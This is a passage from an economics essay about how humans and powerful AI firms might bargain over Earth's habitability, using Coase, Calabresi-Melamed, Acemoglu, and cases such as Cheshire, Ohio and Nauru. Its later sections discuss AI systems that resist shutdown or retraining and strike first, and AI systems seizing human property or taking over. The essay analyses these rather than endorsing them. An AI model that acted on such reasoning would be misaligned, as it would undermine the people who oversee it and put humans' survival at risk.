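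Requiring unanimity creates a different problem, which economists call holdout. Suppose conversion is worth 500 to the buyer and nine of the ten owners have agreed to sell for 45 each. The buyer has promised them 405, so the tenth owner can demand up to 95. Every owner would therefore like to be the last to agree. If they all wait or ask for 95, the sale may never happen, even though a price of 45 each would have suited everyone.

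Requiring unanimous consent from billions of people would nearly forbid the sale in practice. Somebody would almost certainly refuse any price, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result suggests that agreement would be unlikely even if nobody felt that strongly. Unanimity would reassure anyone who wants to keep Earth at any price, but it is less attractive to people so poor that they would rationally sell, because a single wealthy person who enjoys Earth's scenery could block the sale.

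### Stopping one firm at a time

A deal with one firm does not bind the others. Suppose five firms each have the right to use Earth in a way that would make it uninhabitable, and each would gain 12 from doing so. The ten humans would have to pay all five, because if even one firm went ahead, the payments to the others would be worthless.

Buying out the firms one after another would be dangerous for the humans. After paying 12 to each of four firms, they would have 5.2 left each. If the fifth firm then converted Earth, each human would have to spend 4 on habitats, and the remaining 1.2 would be worth only as much to them as 0.24 on a habitable Earth. They would therefore pay the fifth firm up to 4.96 each to prevent the conversion, or nearly 50 in total. This could bring their total payments to almost 98, although at the start they would have paid no more than 88 to keep Earth habitable.

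They could avoid this by making every payment conditional on all five firms agreeing, but each firm could then hold out for more. Payments might also attract new claimants. A firm that never intended to build on Earth could announce a plan to do so, then collect 12 for dropping it.

Having several firms can help humans when humans are selling. Dal Bó finds that a buyer can no longer get what it wants for nothing once a rival also makes offers. But if entering the contest costs even a little, the rival may stay out, and the purchase can remain almost free.

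Firms might also want to restrain one another, since one firm's waste heat, for example, could make its neighbours' machines harder to cool. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines why firms may fail to agree on restraint even when they can all see that they are harming one another. Its model concerns jobs and consumer spending rather than Earth's physical condition, but the bargaining problem is similar.

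In the model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Laid-off workers replace 30 per cent of their lost wages and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so each automated task removes 0.35 of demand. If the sector has ten firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, or 0.035.

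Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into the next task rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a firm goes from automating nothing to automating everything. If *g* is the saving per task, *h* the lost demand and *N* the number of firms, a firm acting alone automates a share of its tasks equal to

*g* − *h*/*N* = 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5 per cent.

If all ten firms chose a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and automate

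*g* − *h* = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent.

When *M* firms cooperate, they count only the part of the loss that falls on them, so each automates a share *g* − *Mh*/*N* of its tasks. Even if nine of the ten firms cooperate, they automate 38.5 per cent of their tasks, while the tenth still automates 66.5 per cent.

For every 100 tasks, each of the ten firms gains about 6.1 from automation if all of them cooperate and only 1.2 if none do. A firm that stays out while the other nine cooperate gains 10. Each firm therefore wants an agreement that binds all the others but not itself, as does each of the ten people buying Earth.

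Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons why an agreement would fail. Firms can't easily observe how much their rivals automate, each firm's contribution to the harm is too small to justify a negotiation of its own, and automation is hard to reverse once a firm has cheated. They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This seems too strong, because on Medema's broad definition the cost of finding out what a rival is doing is a transaction cost. If firms could observe one another and a court would enforce their promises, an agreement among all ten could hold once they had signed it, but they would still have the same reason not to sign.

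They recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to other firms, which is 0.315 in the example. A government can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals can't. It could similarly charge each firm for the harm its waste heat does to everyone else, without waiting for the firms to agree.

Their model would be less useful for explaining why firms might spare humans, because it assumes that workers' spending matters to the firms. If humans owned only a tiny share of all wealth, AI firms would sell mostly to other firms and would lose few customers by making Earth uninhabitable.

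### Letting AI agents bargain

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make Coasean bargaining practical for large groups. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent could raise the price that diesel trucks pay to drive there. A truck's agent would then pay or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price.

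Krier recognises that some residents might hold out for absurd sums. He proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members gain nothing by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price.

However, the club might reject good deals. Suppose nine owners would accept 45 each and the tenth wants 200. The lowest common price that all ten would accept is 200 each, or 2,000 in total, although paying each owner his own minimum would take only 605. A firm willing to pay 1,000 would walk away. If the club instead paid each member the amount he entered, members would again have a reason to exaggerate. Lehrer and Neeman describe this dilemma.

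Economists have designed schemes that check a person's answer against what others know about that person, which in theory can give them a reason to answer honestly. Lehrer and Neeman set these schemes aside partly because tracking how every person relates to every other would be too complicated in a large group. AI agents might be able to do this tracking, but the schemes also rely on strong assumptions about how people's beliefs are connected to their preferences.

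Krier's other remedies for holdouts would be risky if the property at stake were Earth. He suggests that people who repeatedly name very high prices could pay a fee based on those prices. If the fee were 10 per cent, a person with an income of 10 would owe 4.4 if he honestly wanted 44 a year for Earth, and 99, which he could never pay, if he honestly wanted 994. A poor person's claim would then depend on what he could afford, even though he already owned the right.

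He also proposes that a group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose from the veto. He has in mind the many people who pay higher rents when homeowners block new housing. But if AI firms could claim compensation for their lost profit, humans would have to pay to refuse conversion, and the firms would in effect hold the right to convert.

Krier concedes that, because of wealth effects, the outcome would still depend on who holds the rights at the start. He calls the choice of who gets those rights a constitutional question and would leave it to democratic politics. Poor people would receive publicly funded agents, and communities could decide some questions by equal votes instead of payments. But a rich buyer could still buy votes if it could see how people voted. Krier also excludes threats to civilisation, so his proposal does not cover bargaining over the end of Earth's habitability.

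If people nevertheless used such agents for that purpose, the agents would help most when humans held the right in separate shares. Before any buyer arrived, the agents could commit all ten owners to sell only together. The owners would then refuse an offer of 20, because their combined loss is 440. This would work only if courts enforced the commitment and the agents were loyal to their users, which an agent supplied by a firm that wanted to convert Earth might not be.

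Agents would help less with a joint purchase. They could eliminate the small costs of taking part that Dixit and Olson found damaging, but an agent that served only its user would still keep him out of the purchase if enough others were going to pay. The agents might exchange conditional pledges, each promising to pay 6 only if the other nine people did the same. Anyone who refused would then lose Earth along with everyone else, so he would have good reason to join.

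Such pledges are fragile in a large group. Segal considers the case where each acceptance has a small chance of getting lost in the post. If one in a million went missing, a plan that needed all 8 billion people to accept would fail, because about 8,000 acceptances would be lost. The organisers could let the plan go ahead with 8,000 people missing, but then any one person could usually refuse to pay without stopping the purchase.

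*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) shows that automated bargainers can overcome some missing information. In its model, neither side knows its own payoffs at first, and both learn by trying different actions over many rounds. With property rights and payments, they can approach the efficient outcome. But the model has only two players, so neither can leave the bargaining to somebody else.

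Bargaining with many firms would remain difficult even if excellent agents could find the firms quickly and monitor them, because a firm could still profit by staying out of an agreement that restrained its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider workers whose AI agents negotiate severance pay from their employers. The payments reduce excessive automation somewhat, because laid-off workers have more to spend. But some excessive automation remains unless the payments replace all the lost spending, because most of the harm falls on rival firms outside the negotiation.

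## How the right is protected and whether a bargain would be kept

If humans hold the right to a habitable Earth, the law could protect that right in different ways. It could require firms to get humans' consent before converting Earth, allow firms to convert it and pay for the damage, or forbid humans from selling the right at all. None of these rules would protect humans much unless somebody could enforce it against firms far richer than everyone else.

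### Three ways to protect a right

The usual classification of ways to protect a right comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule lets others take a right only if its holder agrees to a price. A liability rule lets them take or destroy it without the holder's agreement if they pay an amount set by a court or other public body. If a right is inalienable, its holder may not sell it.

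The same thing can have all three protections. A buyer needs the owner's agreement to get a house, a government can take it for a road and pay compensation, and a court will cancel the sale if the owner was drunk when he signed.

The earlier cases in which humans held the right assumed a property rule. Humans with an income of 10 wanted at least 44 a year to give up Earth, so firms that valued conversion at 20 had to leave it alone.

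Liability rules exist because agreement can be too hard to reach. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town would pay $10 million for parkland that is worth $8 million to its 1,000 owners, but holdouts may prevent the sale. The government can avoid this by setting the price and taking the land. Courts sometimes set a price for pollution in the same way. In 1970, New York's highest court let a cement plant go on spreading dust as long as it paid its neighbours permanent damages.

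The drawback is that the official price may be wrong. Suppose again that conversion is worth 20 a year to the firms, and a court has to decide how to measure the damage. The last column of the table shows how well off humans end up, measured as the income that would leave them equally well off on a habitable Earth.

| How the court measures the damage | Yearly payment | What the firms do | Humans' standard of living |
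| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of artificial habitats | 4 | Convert and pay | 2 |
| What humans would have paid to keep Earth habitable | 8.8 | Convert and pay | 3 |
| What humans would have accepted to give it up | 44 | Leave Earth alone | 10 |

Under the first measure, humans lose four fifths of their standard of living. They could offer to pay the firms not to convert, but they would offer at most 8, and the firms would want at least 16. A court would still be tempted to use this measure, because builders can quote a price for habitats, whereas people asked what they would accept have a reason to exaggerate.

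A liability rule would sometimes leave humans worse off than a property rule, even if the court set compensation exactly right. If conversion were worth 60 to the firms, humans who could refuse it might bargain for up to 60, but under a liability rule they would get the court's figure of 44.

Calabresi and Melamed explain that the law doesn't simply charge thieves for what they take because a thief's willingness to pay an official estimate doesn't show that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. They accept liability rules for road accidents because a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. Firms planning to convert Earth could not use that justification, since they would know what they were going to do and to whom. They could still argue that 8 billion people are too many to bargain with, which is the reason Calabresi and Melamed give for using liability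 rules against polluters.

Calabresi and Melamed also noticed a possibility that earlier lawyers had mostly overlooked, in which the polluter holds the right to pollute but the victims can force it to stop by paying compensation set by a public body. In 1972, Arizona's supreme court did something similar when it ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a new housing development and made the developer pay for the move.

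Having a court fix the compensation would not help humans with an income of 10 against firms that would lose 20. It would help in the earlier case of ten people facing five firms, each of which would gain 12 from conversion. The people would pay up to 88 in total, but each firm could hold out for more than 12. If a court fixed the compensation at 12 per firm, a government could tax each person 6 to raise the 60 needed to stop all five firms.

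There is also an efficiency argument for initially giving the right to humans. If one side could easily buy the right but the other could not easily buy it back, Calabresi and Melamed would give it to the side that has trouble buying, unless that side could clearly avoid the harm more cheaply. If this turns out to be a mistake, the other side can correct it by buying the right. Humans would have more trouble buying, because billions of people struggle to raise money together, while a rich firm can make an offer to everyone on Earth.

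The argument is weaker if ownership is divided into shares, because a buyer may then be able to collect them for far less than Earth is worth to the owners, and the purchase would not be evidence of efficiency. The argument is stronger because converting Earth is irreversible, a point Calabresi and Melamed do not discuss. If humans wrongly hold the right, they can sell it later, but if firms wrongly hold it and convert Earth, no later sale can undo the mistake.

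### What damages for Earth would come to

If conversion would kill people, a court might start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one death among them on average. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of their own death, the value is $14.2 million. This is the current American figure from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated to 2025 prices and incomes.

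*Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. At $14.2 million per life, the total is about $118,000 trillion. That is around 930 times world output in 2026, which will be about $126 trillion according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

Output would have to double almost ten times before one year's production could cover the whole sum. At the 3.1 per cent growth the IMF expects this year, that would take about 220 years. An AI economy growing at 20 per cent a year would get there in under 40. It could start paying sooner if it borrowed, because it would then need to cover only the interest at first, which at 5 per cent a year would be about 47 times present output.

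The total also depends on applying the American figure of $14.2 million to everyone. People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, and their governments generally use lower values. American output per person is roughly $90,000 a year, so $14.2 million is about 160 years of it. If every country used the same multiple of its own output per person, the total would fall to about 160 times annual world output.

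Damages calculated this way would make Earth cheapest when humans were poorest. If everyone's income fell to a tenth of its previous level, the damages would too. Poverty also lowers the price in a voluntary sale, but humans can at least refuse to sell.

The larger problem is that the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid *small* risks. In the earlier formula for risks of death, a person with wealth of 10 wanted 0.10 to accept a 1 per cent risk. No finite sum would be enough for him to accept certain death, but multiplying by 100 gives a price of 10. Humans would therefore not agree to die for the $118,000 trillion, even if somebody could pay it.

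It is also unclear who would receive the money. Damages for a death normally go to the victim's family. (Until Parliament changed the rule in 1846, English common law gave the family nothing, which could make it cheaper to kill someone than to injure him.) If conversion killed everyone, the firms would pay no damages because no relatives would be left to sue, although they would face enormous damages if some people survived.

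Bankruptcy also limits how much the threat of damages can deter a firm. A firm with assets of 100 can lose at most 100 in court, so raising the damages from 200 to 200 million gives it no further reason to be careful.

The value of a statistical life is more useful for charging firms for risks while everyone is still alive. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everybody would cost a firm $14.20 per person, or about $118 billion in total. A one-in-a-thousand risk would cost about $118 trillion, nearly a year's world output. In a related proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts could add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the company risked and could never have paid for.

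Charging for risk in advance doesn't require survivors, but somebody has to estimate the risk, and an estimate ten times too low makes the charge ten times too small. The charge would also cover only the deaths of people now alive and leave out those who would otherwise have been born. If everyone survived in artificial habitats, there would be no deaths to charge for, and the court would again have to choose among the measures in the table.

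### Forbidding the sale

Making the right inalienable would avoid the need for a price. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons a society might forbid a sale that both parties want. One is that the sale may harm other people. If a landowner sells to a polluter, his neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to get together and pay him not to sell. Calabresi and Melamed apply this to people not yet born, who may inherit "a despoiled, hazardous environmental condition which they are powerless to reverse".

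People may also want to limit their own future choices. Humans who expected to become poor might ban the sale while they were still comfortable, because they feared what they would agree to later. A third reason is paternalism, the belief that others know better than the seller what is good for him. This is harder to apply to a sale by all of humanity, because only other humans could overrule the sellers, and they have never lived on a converted Earth either.

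If a sale really would benefit everyone, a ban would leave humans much worse off. Suppose the habitats are as good as assumed earlier, humans have an income of 10, and conversion is worth 1,000 a year to the firms. Nash's bargaining solution then gives a price of about 338. After paying for habitats, humans would have 344 to spend, worth as much to them as 69 on a habitable Earth. A ban would keep them at 10, about a seventh of the standard of living they could have had.

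Calabresi and Melamed warn that people may give high-minded reasons for a ban whose main effect is to benefit a particular group. In their example, a rule makes a town's right to clean water inalienable, supposedly for the good of the townspeople, but it preserves a beautiful resort for the very wealthy and puts the townspeople out of work. People who own attractive land might likewise support a ban on selling Earth, while those who own nothing would give up the most.

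The law could instead allow the sale only if people had already lived in the habitats for a generation, there was a place for everyone, and humans' income was high enough that they weren't selling to escape hunger. In the earlier case where firms offered 30, humans agreed only if their income was below 6.5, so a minimum income of 7 would have stopped that sale, but it would still allow the sale at 338.

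Some authority would have to certify that the sellers met these conditions, and the firms would have good reason to influence it. A ban has the same weakness, because firms that cannot buy the right from humans might instead spend their money on getting the legislature to change or repeal the law.

### Who holds the right today

No country's law was written with the conversion of Earth in mind. In general, a firm may release heat or gas unless a rule forbids it. Many rules forbid particular kinds of pollution. American law, for instance, limits the hot water that power stations discharge into rivers, and a treaty restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But no major treaty limits the total heat that industry may release, so firms could lawfully begin the kind of warming described earlier and would, in practice, hold the right until governments acted.

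In July 2022, the UN General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none with eight abstentions. The resolution does not bind governments or give anyone a way to sue. It has more force in countries whose laws recognise a similar right, as most now do in some form.

In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. This duty comes partly from customary international law, so a state cannot escape it by leaving a climate treaty. A state that breaks this duty may have to stop the harmful conduct. It may also have to pay compensation if the claimant can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

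An advisory opinion is not binding, although courts give it great weight as a statement of binding law. The duty to stop works somewhat like a property rule, and the duty to compensate somewhat like a liability rule. But the underlying duty requires effort, not success, so a state that tries hard and fails may have complied. It also applies to states, so it would restrain AI firms only through governments able to control them.

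Claims against companies are less developed. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked a German court to make the power company RWE pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, matching its share of historical emissions. In May 2025 the court in Hamm rejected the claim because the flood risk to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for such harm.

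Humans therefore have the beginnings of a legal right to a habitable climate, and it is stronger against governments than against firms. The law does not clearly settle whether they could sell this right.

### Why the stronger party can reopen a deal

Coase's result assumes that the parties keep their bargain. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary contracts, because a court can make a reluctant party pay, but much less reasonable if one party is stronger than the court.

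This problem also arises in politics. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that those who would gain from a better policy often cannot arrange to pay off those who would lose. The state enforces contracts between citizens, but no outside party can enforce a contract against the state. If such payments could always be arranged, a political version of the Coase theorem would hold, and societies would choose efficient policies whoever had power.

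A ruler might promise to stop taking everything his subjects produce in return for a moderate tax, but he could break the promise after the harvest. Or he might give up power in return for a pension, but his former subjects could then stop paying it because he could no longer force them to. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem.

Acemoglu points to Korea as evidence that bad policies can persist. North and South had about the same income per person in 1950, but by the late 1990s the South's was around ten times higher. With a gap that large, the gains from reform would be more than enough to pay the North's leaders to accept it, if anyone could guarantee that the payments would continue. Mistaken beliefs might explain the North's original choice, but Acemoglu finds it hard to believe that its leaders still had not noticed the results.

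People can keep promises without outside enforcement if both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. In Acemoglu's model, citizens can hide from the tax collector by producing less efficiently, so a ruler who takes everything once will find little to take later. Suppose he can seize a harvest worth 1 now, or collect a tax of 0.1 every year, starting now. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the yearly tax is worth more to him, so he keeps his promise to take only the tax. At 20 per cent he takes the harvest. He also takes it at 5 per cent if he has a one in ten chance of losing power each year, because he may not be there to collect later taxes.

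Humans who sold Earth would be in the position of the ruler who steps down. After the sale, the firms would already have what they wanted from them, while the humans would still be waiting for their next payment.

Suppose the firms have promised to pay *P* a year. If they stop, they save *P* this year and every year after, but from next year on they lose *L* a year in trade, reputation or penalties. Let *β* be the value today of one dollar a year from now. The firms will keep paying only if

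*βL* ≥ *P*.

With *β* at 0.95, the firms' promise to pay 44 is believable only if breaking it would cost them more than 46 a year. If humans' work and goodwill were worth only 2 a year to the firms, the largest believable payment would be 1.9, less than half the cost of the habitats.

Humans who understood this would refuse to sell, even if conversion were worth 1,000 to the firms and both sides would gain from an honest sale. Their refusal would keep Earth habitable only if the firms could not take it without their consent. A party with enough power cannot credibly promise not to use it, which is the other half of Acemoglu's problem.

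Humans who bought Earth from the firms would face a similar problem. Suppose the firms hold the right, conversion is worth 5 a year to them, and humans agree to pay 6. The next year, the firms could threaten to convert Earth unless humans paid more, up to the humans' limit of 8.8. Buying a permanent right early would protect humans only if someone could hold the firms to the sale.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if committing meant giving up some power. However, laboratory subjects play under rules that the experimenter enforces.

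Some arrangements would reduce how much humans had to trust the firms. The firms could build the habitats and hand them over before converting any of Earth, although humans would still need energy and spare parts. They could also convert Earth region by region, paying for each region before converting it. Humans could then stop selling if a payment failed to arrive, but this would protect them only while enough of the planet remained habitable to be worth keeping. They would again have nothing to withhold once they had sold the last region.

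A government stronger than any single firm could enforce the payments. Acemoglu finds that rulers keep their promises more often when citizens have a good chance of removing those who break them. Voting rights over the firms, or over the state that regulates them, might give humans that power. If the AI economy were more powerful than every government, humans would need some of the AI firms to enforce the bargain against the others.

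### Whether AI systems would protect human property to protect their own

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems could have a selfish reason to respect what humans own. If they held property themselves, seizing human property would make each of them wonder whether its own would be taken next. Investment and trade would decline as everyone tried to protect themselves, so even those who gained from the seizure might end up poorer.

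Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take that property, and Alaska could not defend itself. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems liking humans or needing their work. Even a system whose only goal was to have paperclips might do better by earning money and buying them than by joining a risky revolt.

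Assadi admits that this would fail if one AI system became so powerful that it needed no one else. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. It would also fail if AI systems could coordinate so well that they had no use for property rights. He doubts they could, because they would still hide information from one another, and an enforcement system they built together might contain a secret flaw. He adds that being worse at coordination is not always dangerous, since Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach and still leaves him alone.

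A harder problem is that AI systems might agree to respect only one another's property. Owners need not fear the seizure of other people's property if they can see a clear line between themselves and the victims. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee off their land, while white settlers' titles stayed secure. In 1868 one section of the Fourteenth Amendment cancelled the Confederacy's debts and guaranteed the federal government's, and investors kept lending to the federal government.

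Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and fought longer wars. But those tribes could still fight, whereas humans with nothing the firms needed and no means of resisting could not hurt the firms in a similar way. He concedes that the British may have gained by seizing everything in Tasmania, where he says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks humans would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

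If AI systems develop gradually inside companies that humans also own, the line between the two groups will be harder to draw. This matters for how the firms would pay for Earth. They could easily cancel a special pension paid only to humans without alarming anyone else. If they instead paid in ordinary shares that AI owners also held, stopping the dividends would hurt those owners too, though the firms might still try to single out human shareholders.

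Assadi's argument is less useful for habitability itself, because nobody owns it under present law. AI firms could respect every land title and bank account on Earth while their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. Secure property would even protect the factories that produced the heat. For his argument to cover habitability, the law would first have to make it something humans own, in a form that AI owners would not want weakened.

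### Whether trade would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to own property, but they base their argument on what humans and AI systems would gain by trading. They start from present law, under which an AI system belongs to a company that can switch it off or retrain it. A system whose goals differ from the company's has a reason to resist, and the company, expecting this, has a reason to act first. Threatening the system with punishment does little to deter it if it already expects the company to shut it down.

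Suppose, as an illustration, that each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with 0. Each side then does better by 1 if it attacks, whatever the other side does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Now suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff while both are peaceful. Peace is then worth 5 to each, and neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

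Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They hope that humans and AI systems would then make billions of small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine. Courts could enforce each exchange, and together the exchanges would make peace worth more than war. Salib and Goldstein do not think the two sides could simply agree not to destroy each other, because if one side broke the agreement, the other would not survive to sue.

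A sale of Earth would be closer to the agreement they think nobody could enforce. It would be a single enormous exchange, after which the firms would have no reason to trade with humans unless humans had something else to offer.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal also needs trade with humans to stay valuable. If trade gave each side only 0.5 in the example, peace would be worth 3.5 and a surprise attack 4. They argue that comparative advantage could keep human work useful even after machines were better at everything. But machines could still gain more by taking what humans have than by trading for it. If human services were worth 2 a year to the firms and conversion were worth 20, trade alone would not stop them from taking Earth. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners.

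An AI system could also trade with humans while they were useful and take Earth once they were not. Trade would then only postpone the conflict, while making the AI system richer. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but judge that the rights, where they had any effect, would usually make humans safer.

One argument for giving AI systems property rights is that they would then have something to lose. A court could fine an AI system for violence or fraud, just as it fines a company, but a fine would do little to deter a system that owns nothing. Property rights would also make a liability rule for Earth more workable, since damages deter only those who can pay them. But these deterrents would work only while the courts could still collect from the AI systems, and the same property rights might let those systems grow rich enough to ignore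 the courts.

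## Four cases of bargaining over habitable places

Poor communities have sold, or refused to sell, the places where they live to much richer parties. A power company bought most of an Ohio village, three governments mined the Pacific island of Nauru, Ecuador offered to leave oil under a rainforest, and an Italian businessman stored toxic waste in a Nigerian port. These cases show how people behaved when they faced smaller versions of the choices in the model.

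### Cheshire, Ohio

In 2002 the village of Cheshire had 221 residents and about 90 homes, and stood next to the Gavin plant, a very large coal-fired power station. The year before, the plant's owner, American Electric Power, had fitted equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, but it increased another pollutant, and in some weather a blue haze of sulphuric acid sank onto the village. People reported burning eyes, headaches and white burns on their lips.

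It was unclear whether the law favoured the company or the residents. That April, American Electric Power (2002) maintained that its emissions had never exceeded any health-based standard. ATSDR, the American agency that studies exposure to toxic substances, concluded that the pollution was a public health hazard to some residents, particularly people with asthma. Both could have been right, because the official standards for sulphur dioxide at the time averaged its level over three hours or longer, but a high level can tighten an asthmatic's airways within a few minutes. In July 2001 a monitor on the village hall read 565 parts per billion, more than five times the lowest level known to affect asthmatics, before the level rose beyond what the monitor could measure.

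The residents hired lawyers, who, instead of suing, suggested that the company buy the village. The plant manager told the Los Angeles Times that the idea seemed crazy until he remembered that the company needed riverfront land for unloading coal (*To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*). The company agreed to pay $20 million, less than three hours of its $61 billion annual revenue, for about 200 parcels. Homeowners would get roughly three times their property's value, and renters $5,000 for each year they had lived there, according to Sidoti's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue*.

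The company offered three times the value of a house, but its plant had already made the houses hard to sell. The village clerk told Sidoti that property values were so low that her family could never have sold their home. A former mayor feared that a house whose owner turned the company down "probably won't be worth a dime". In the earlier model, the firms could lower the price of Earth by first making humans poorer. The plant similarly weakened the sellers' position, though nobody has shown that the company intended this.

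Coase would have asked whether it was cheaper to stop the haze or to move the people. The company spent about $7 million on reducing the haze, and by August most residents told the Los Angeles Times they had seen no major pollution problems since the spring. The sale went ahead even though the cheaper remedy had largely worked, probably because the company also wanted land and an end to legal claims. Paying for the repair themselves would have cost the residents about $32,000 each, and two thirds of them had low or moderate incomes.

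The Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company* reported that sellers had to give up their right to sue over any later health problems. Neither side knew what that right was worth, since an illness might not appear for years.

About a dozen people refused. Beulah Hern, who was 82, turned down about $242,000 for the riverfront house she and her late husband had built. She wanted $1.5 million in August and $1 million in September. Some of this may have been bargaining, because she told Sidoti that she had already picked out another house and knew she would have to move. Gladys Rife, who was 80, wanted to stay whatever the company paid. A few other elderly people, for whom leaving home would have been the worst loss, sold their houses but kept the right to live in them rent-free until they died.

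Some owners had more power than others because the company could have withdrawn if the deal did not include the plots it most needed. But when the sale closed in September, American Electric Power (2002) said that once it had enough land, the refusals no longer affected the importance of the deal. Hern could refuse to sell her own house, but that could not preserve the village.

Most residents acted together. The company never negotiated with individual owners, and the residents and their lawyers decided how to divide the money. This kept the company from buying the cheapest plots first and using them to pressure everyone else, but it did not guarantee a good price. An 87-year-old resident complained in The Independent's *Power firm buys town for $20m* that the village had "just accepted the first offer".

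People just outside the village limits breathed the same air, but the company didn't offer to buy their homes. About 82 people from the area sued in 2004. The West Virginia Record's *Settlement entered in AEP's sulfur case* reports that they won limits on emissions and regular reports, but no money. Meanwhile, a vote to dissolve the village failed. The Ironton Tribune's *Cheshire is growing again after latest annexation* (2005) reported that only 21 residents remained by 2005, and that the county had approved an annexation that would add about 120.

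The plant has since changed owners and was still burning coal in 2025, according to WYSU (2025). Its smoke also travels hundreds of miles. Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Community and health impacts of the coal-fired Gavin Power Plant* (2025) estimates 2,200 excess deaths from 1999 to 2020, or about 100 a year. At the $14.2 million per life that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is a loss of $1.4 billion a year. The group wants the plant closed, and such estimates depend heavily on the model used. But even a tenth of that loss would add up to more than the price of the village every two months. The people downwind had no part in the sale, and most probably never knew there was anything to negotiate.

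### Nauru

Nauru is an island of 21 square kilometres that once had some of the world's richest phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Mining began in the 1900s, when a British company paid landowners about half a penny a ton. After the First World War, Australia, Britain and New Zealand took over the island under a League of Nations mandate, and their joint board supplied the phosphate to their own farmers at roughly what it cost to dig up. Nauruans owned the land, but they couldn't refuse the mining or look for a better buyer. In legal terms, their ownership was protected only by a liability rule, and the buyer set the compensation.

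Phosphate mining on Nauru strips the ground down to tall coral pinnacles, where nobody can farm or easily build. By the early 1960s the Australian government thought the Nauruans would eventually have to leave, and it offered them Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. They would have had far more land there, Australian citizenship and a local council. They refused in 1964 because Australia would not give them sovereignty over the island and they expected to disappear as a separate people if they moved.

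Nauru became independent in 1968, bought the mining operation and began to sell phosphate at much higher prices. India Environment Portal's *From riches to rags* reports that royalties gave its 10,000 people an average income of $20,000 a year. World phosphate prices rose sharply in the 1970s, so the gain was partly luck, but the Nauruans benefited from the rise only because they now owned the industry. The half-penny royalty seems to reflect their lack of power to refuse at least as much as their poverty.

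Although the Nauruans could now have stopped the mining, their own state company dug up much of what was left, until about four fifths of the island was unusable. They had refused to exchange Nauru for another island, but they sold most of it a shipload at a time. Each shipload paid for schools, hospitals and imported food, and mining it did only a little more damage to an already badly scarred plateau.

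In May 1989 Nauru sued Australia over land mined before independence. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992) records Australia's argument that the Nauruans had given up any such claim before independence. The court rejected this and all but one of Australia's other objections, but it never ruled on whether Australia was responsible, because the two countries settled in August 1993. Under PacLII's *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), Australia promised A$107 million, or about A$10,700 for each Nauruan, with the first A$10 million due within three weeks. The agreement describes the money as help with Nauru's "post-phosphate future". In return Nauru dropped its claims against all three governments, much as the sellers in Cheshire had to drop theirs against the power company.

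Nauru had to become a state before it could bring the case, because only states can sue in that court. Humans who had sold Earth's habitability would be in a worse position than Nauru if their governments and the court that could hear their complaint had both disappeared.

Nauru also saved part of its royalties for when the phosphate ran out. The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its managers bought hotels and office buildings, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. Nauru also put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed. Corruption, bad investments and borrowing to cover government spending depleted the fund, and in 2004 creditors forced the sale of the tower and other properties.

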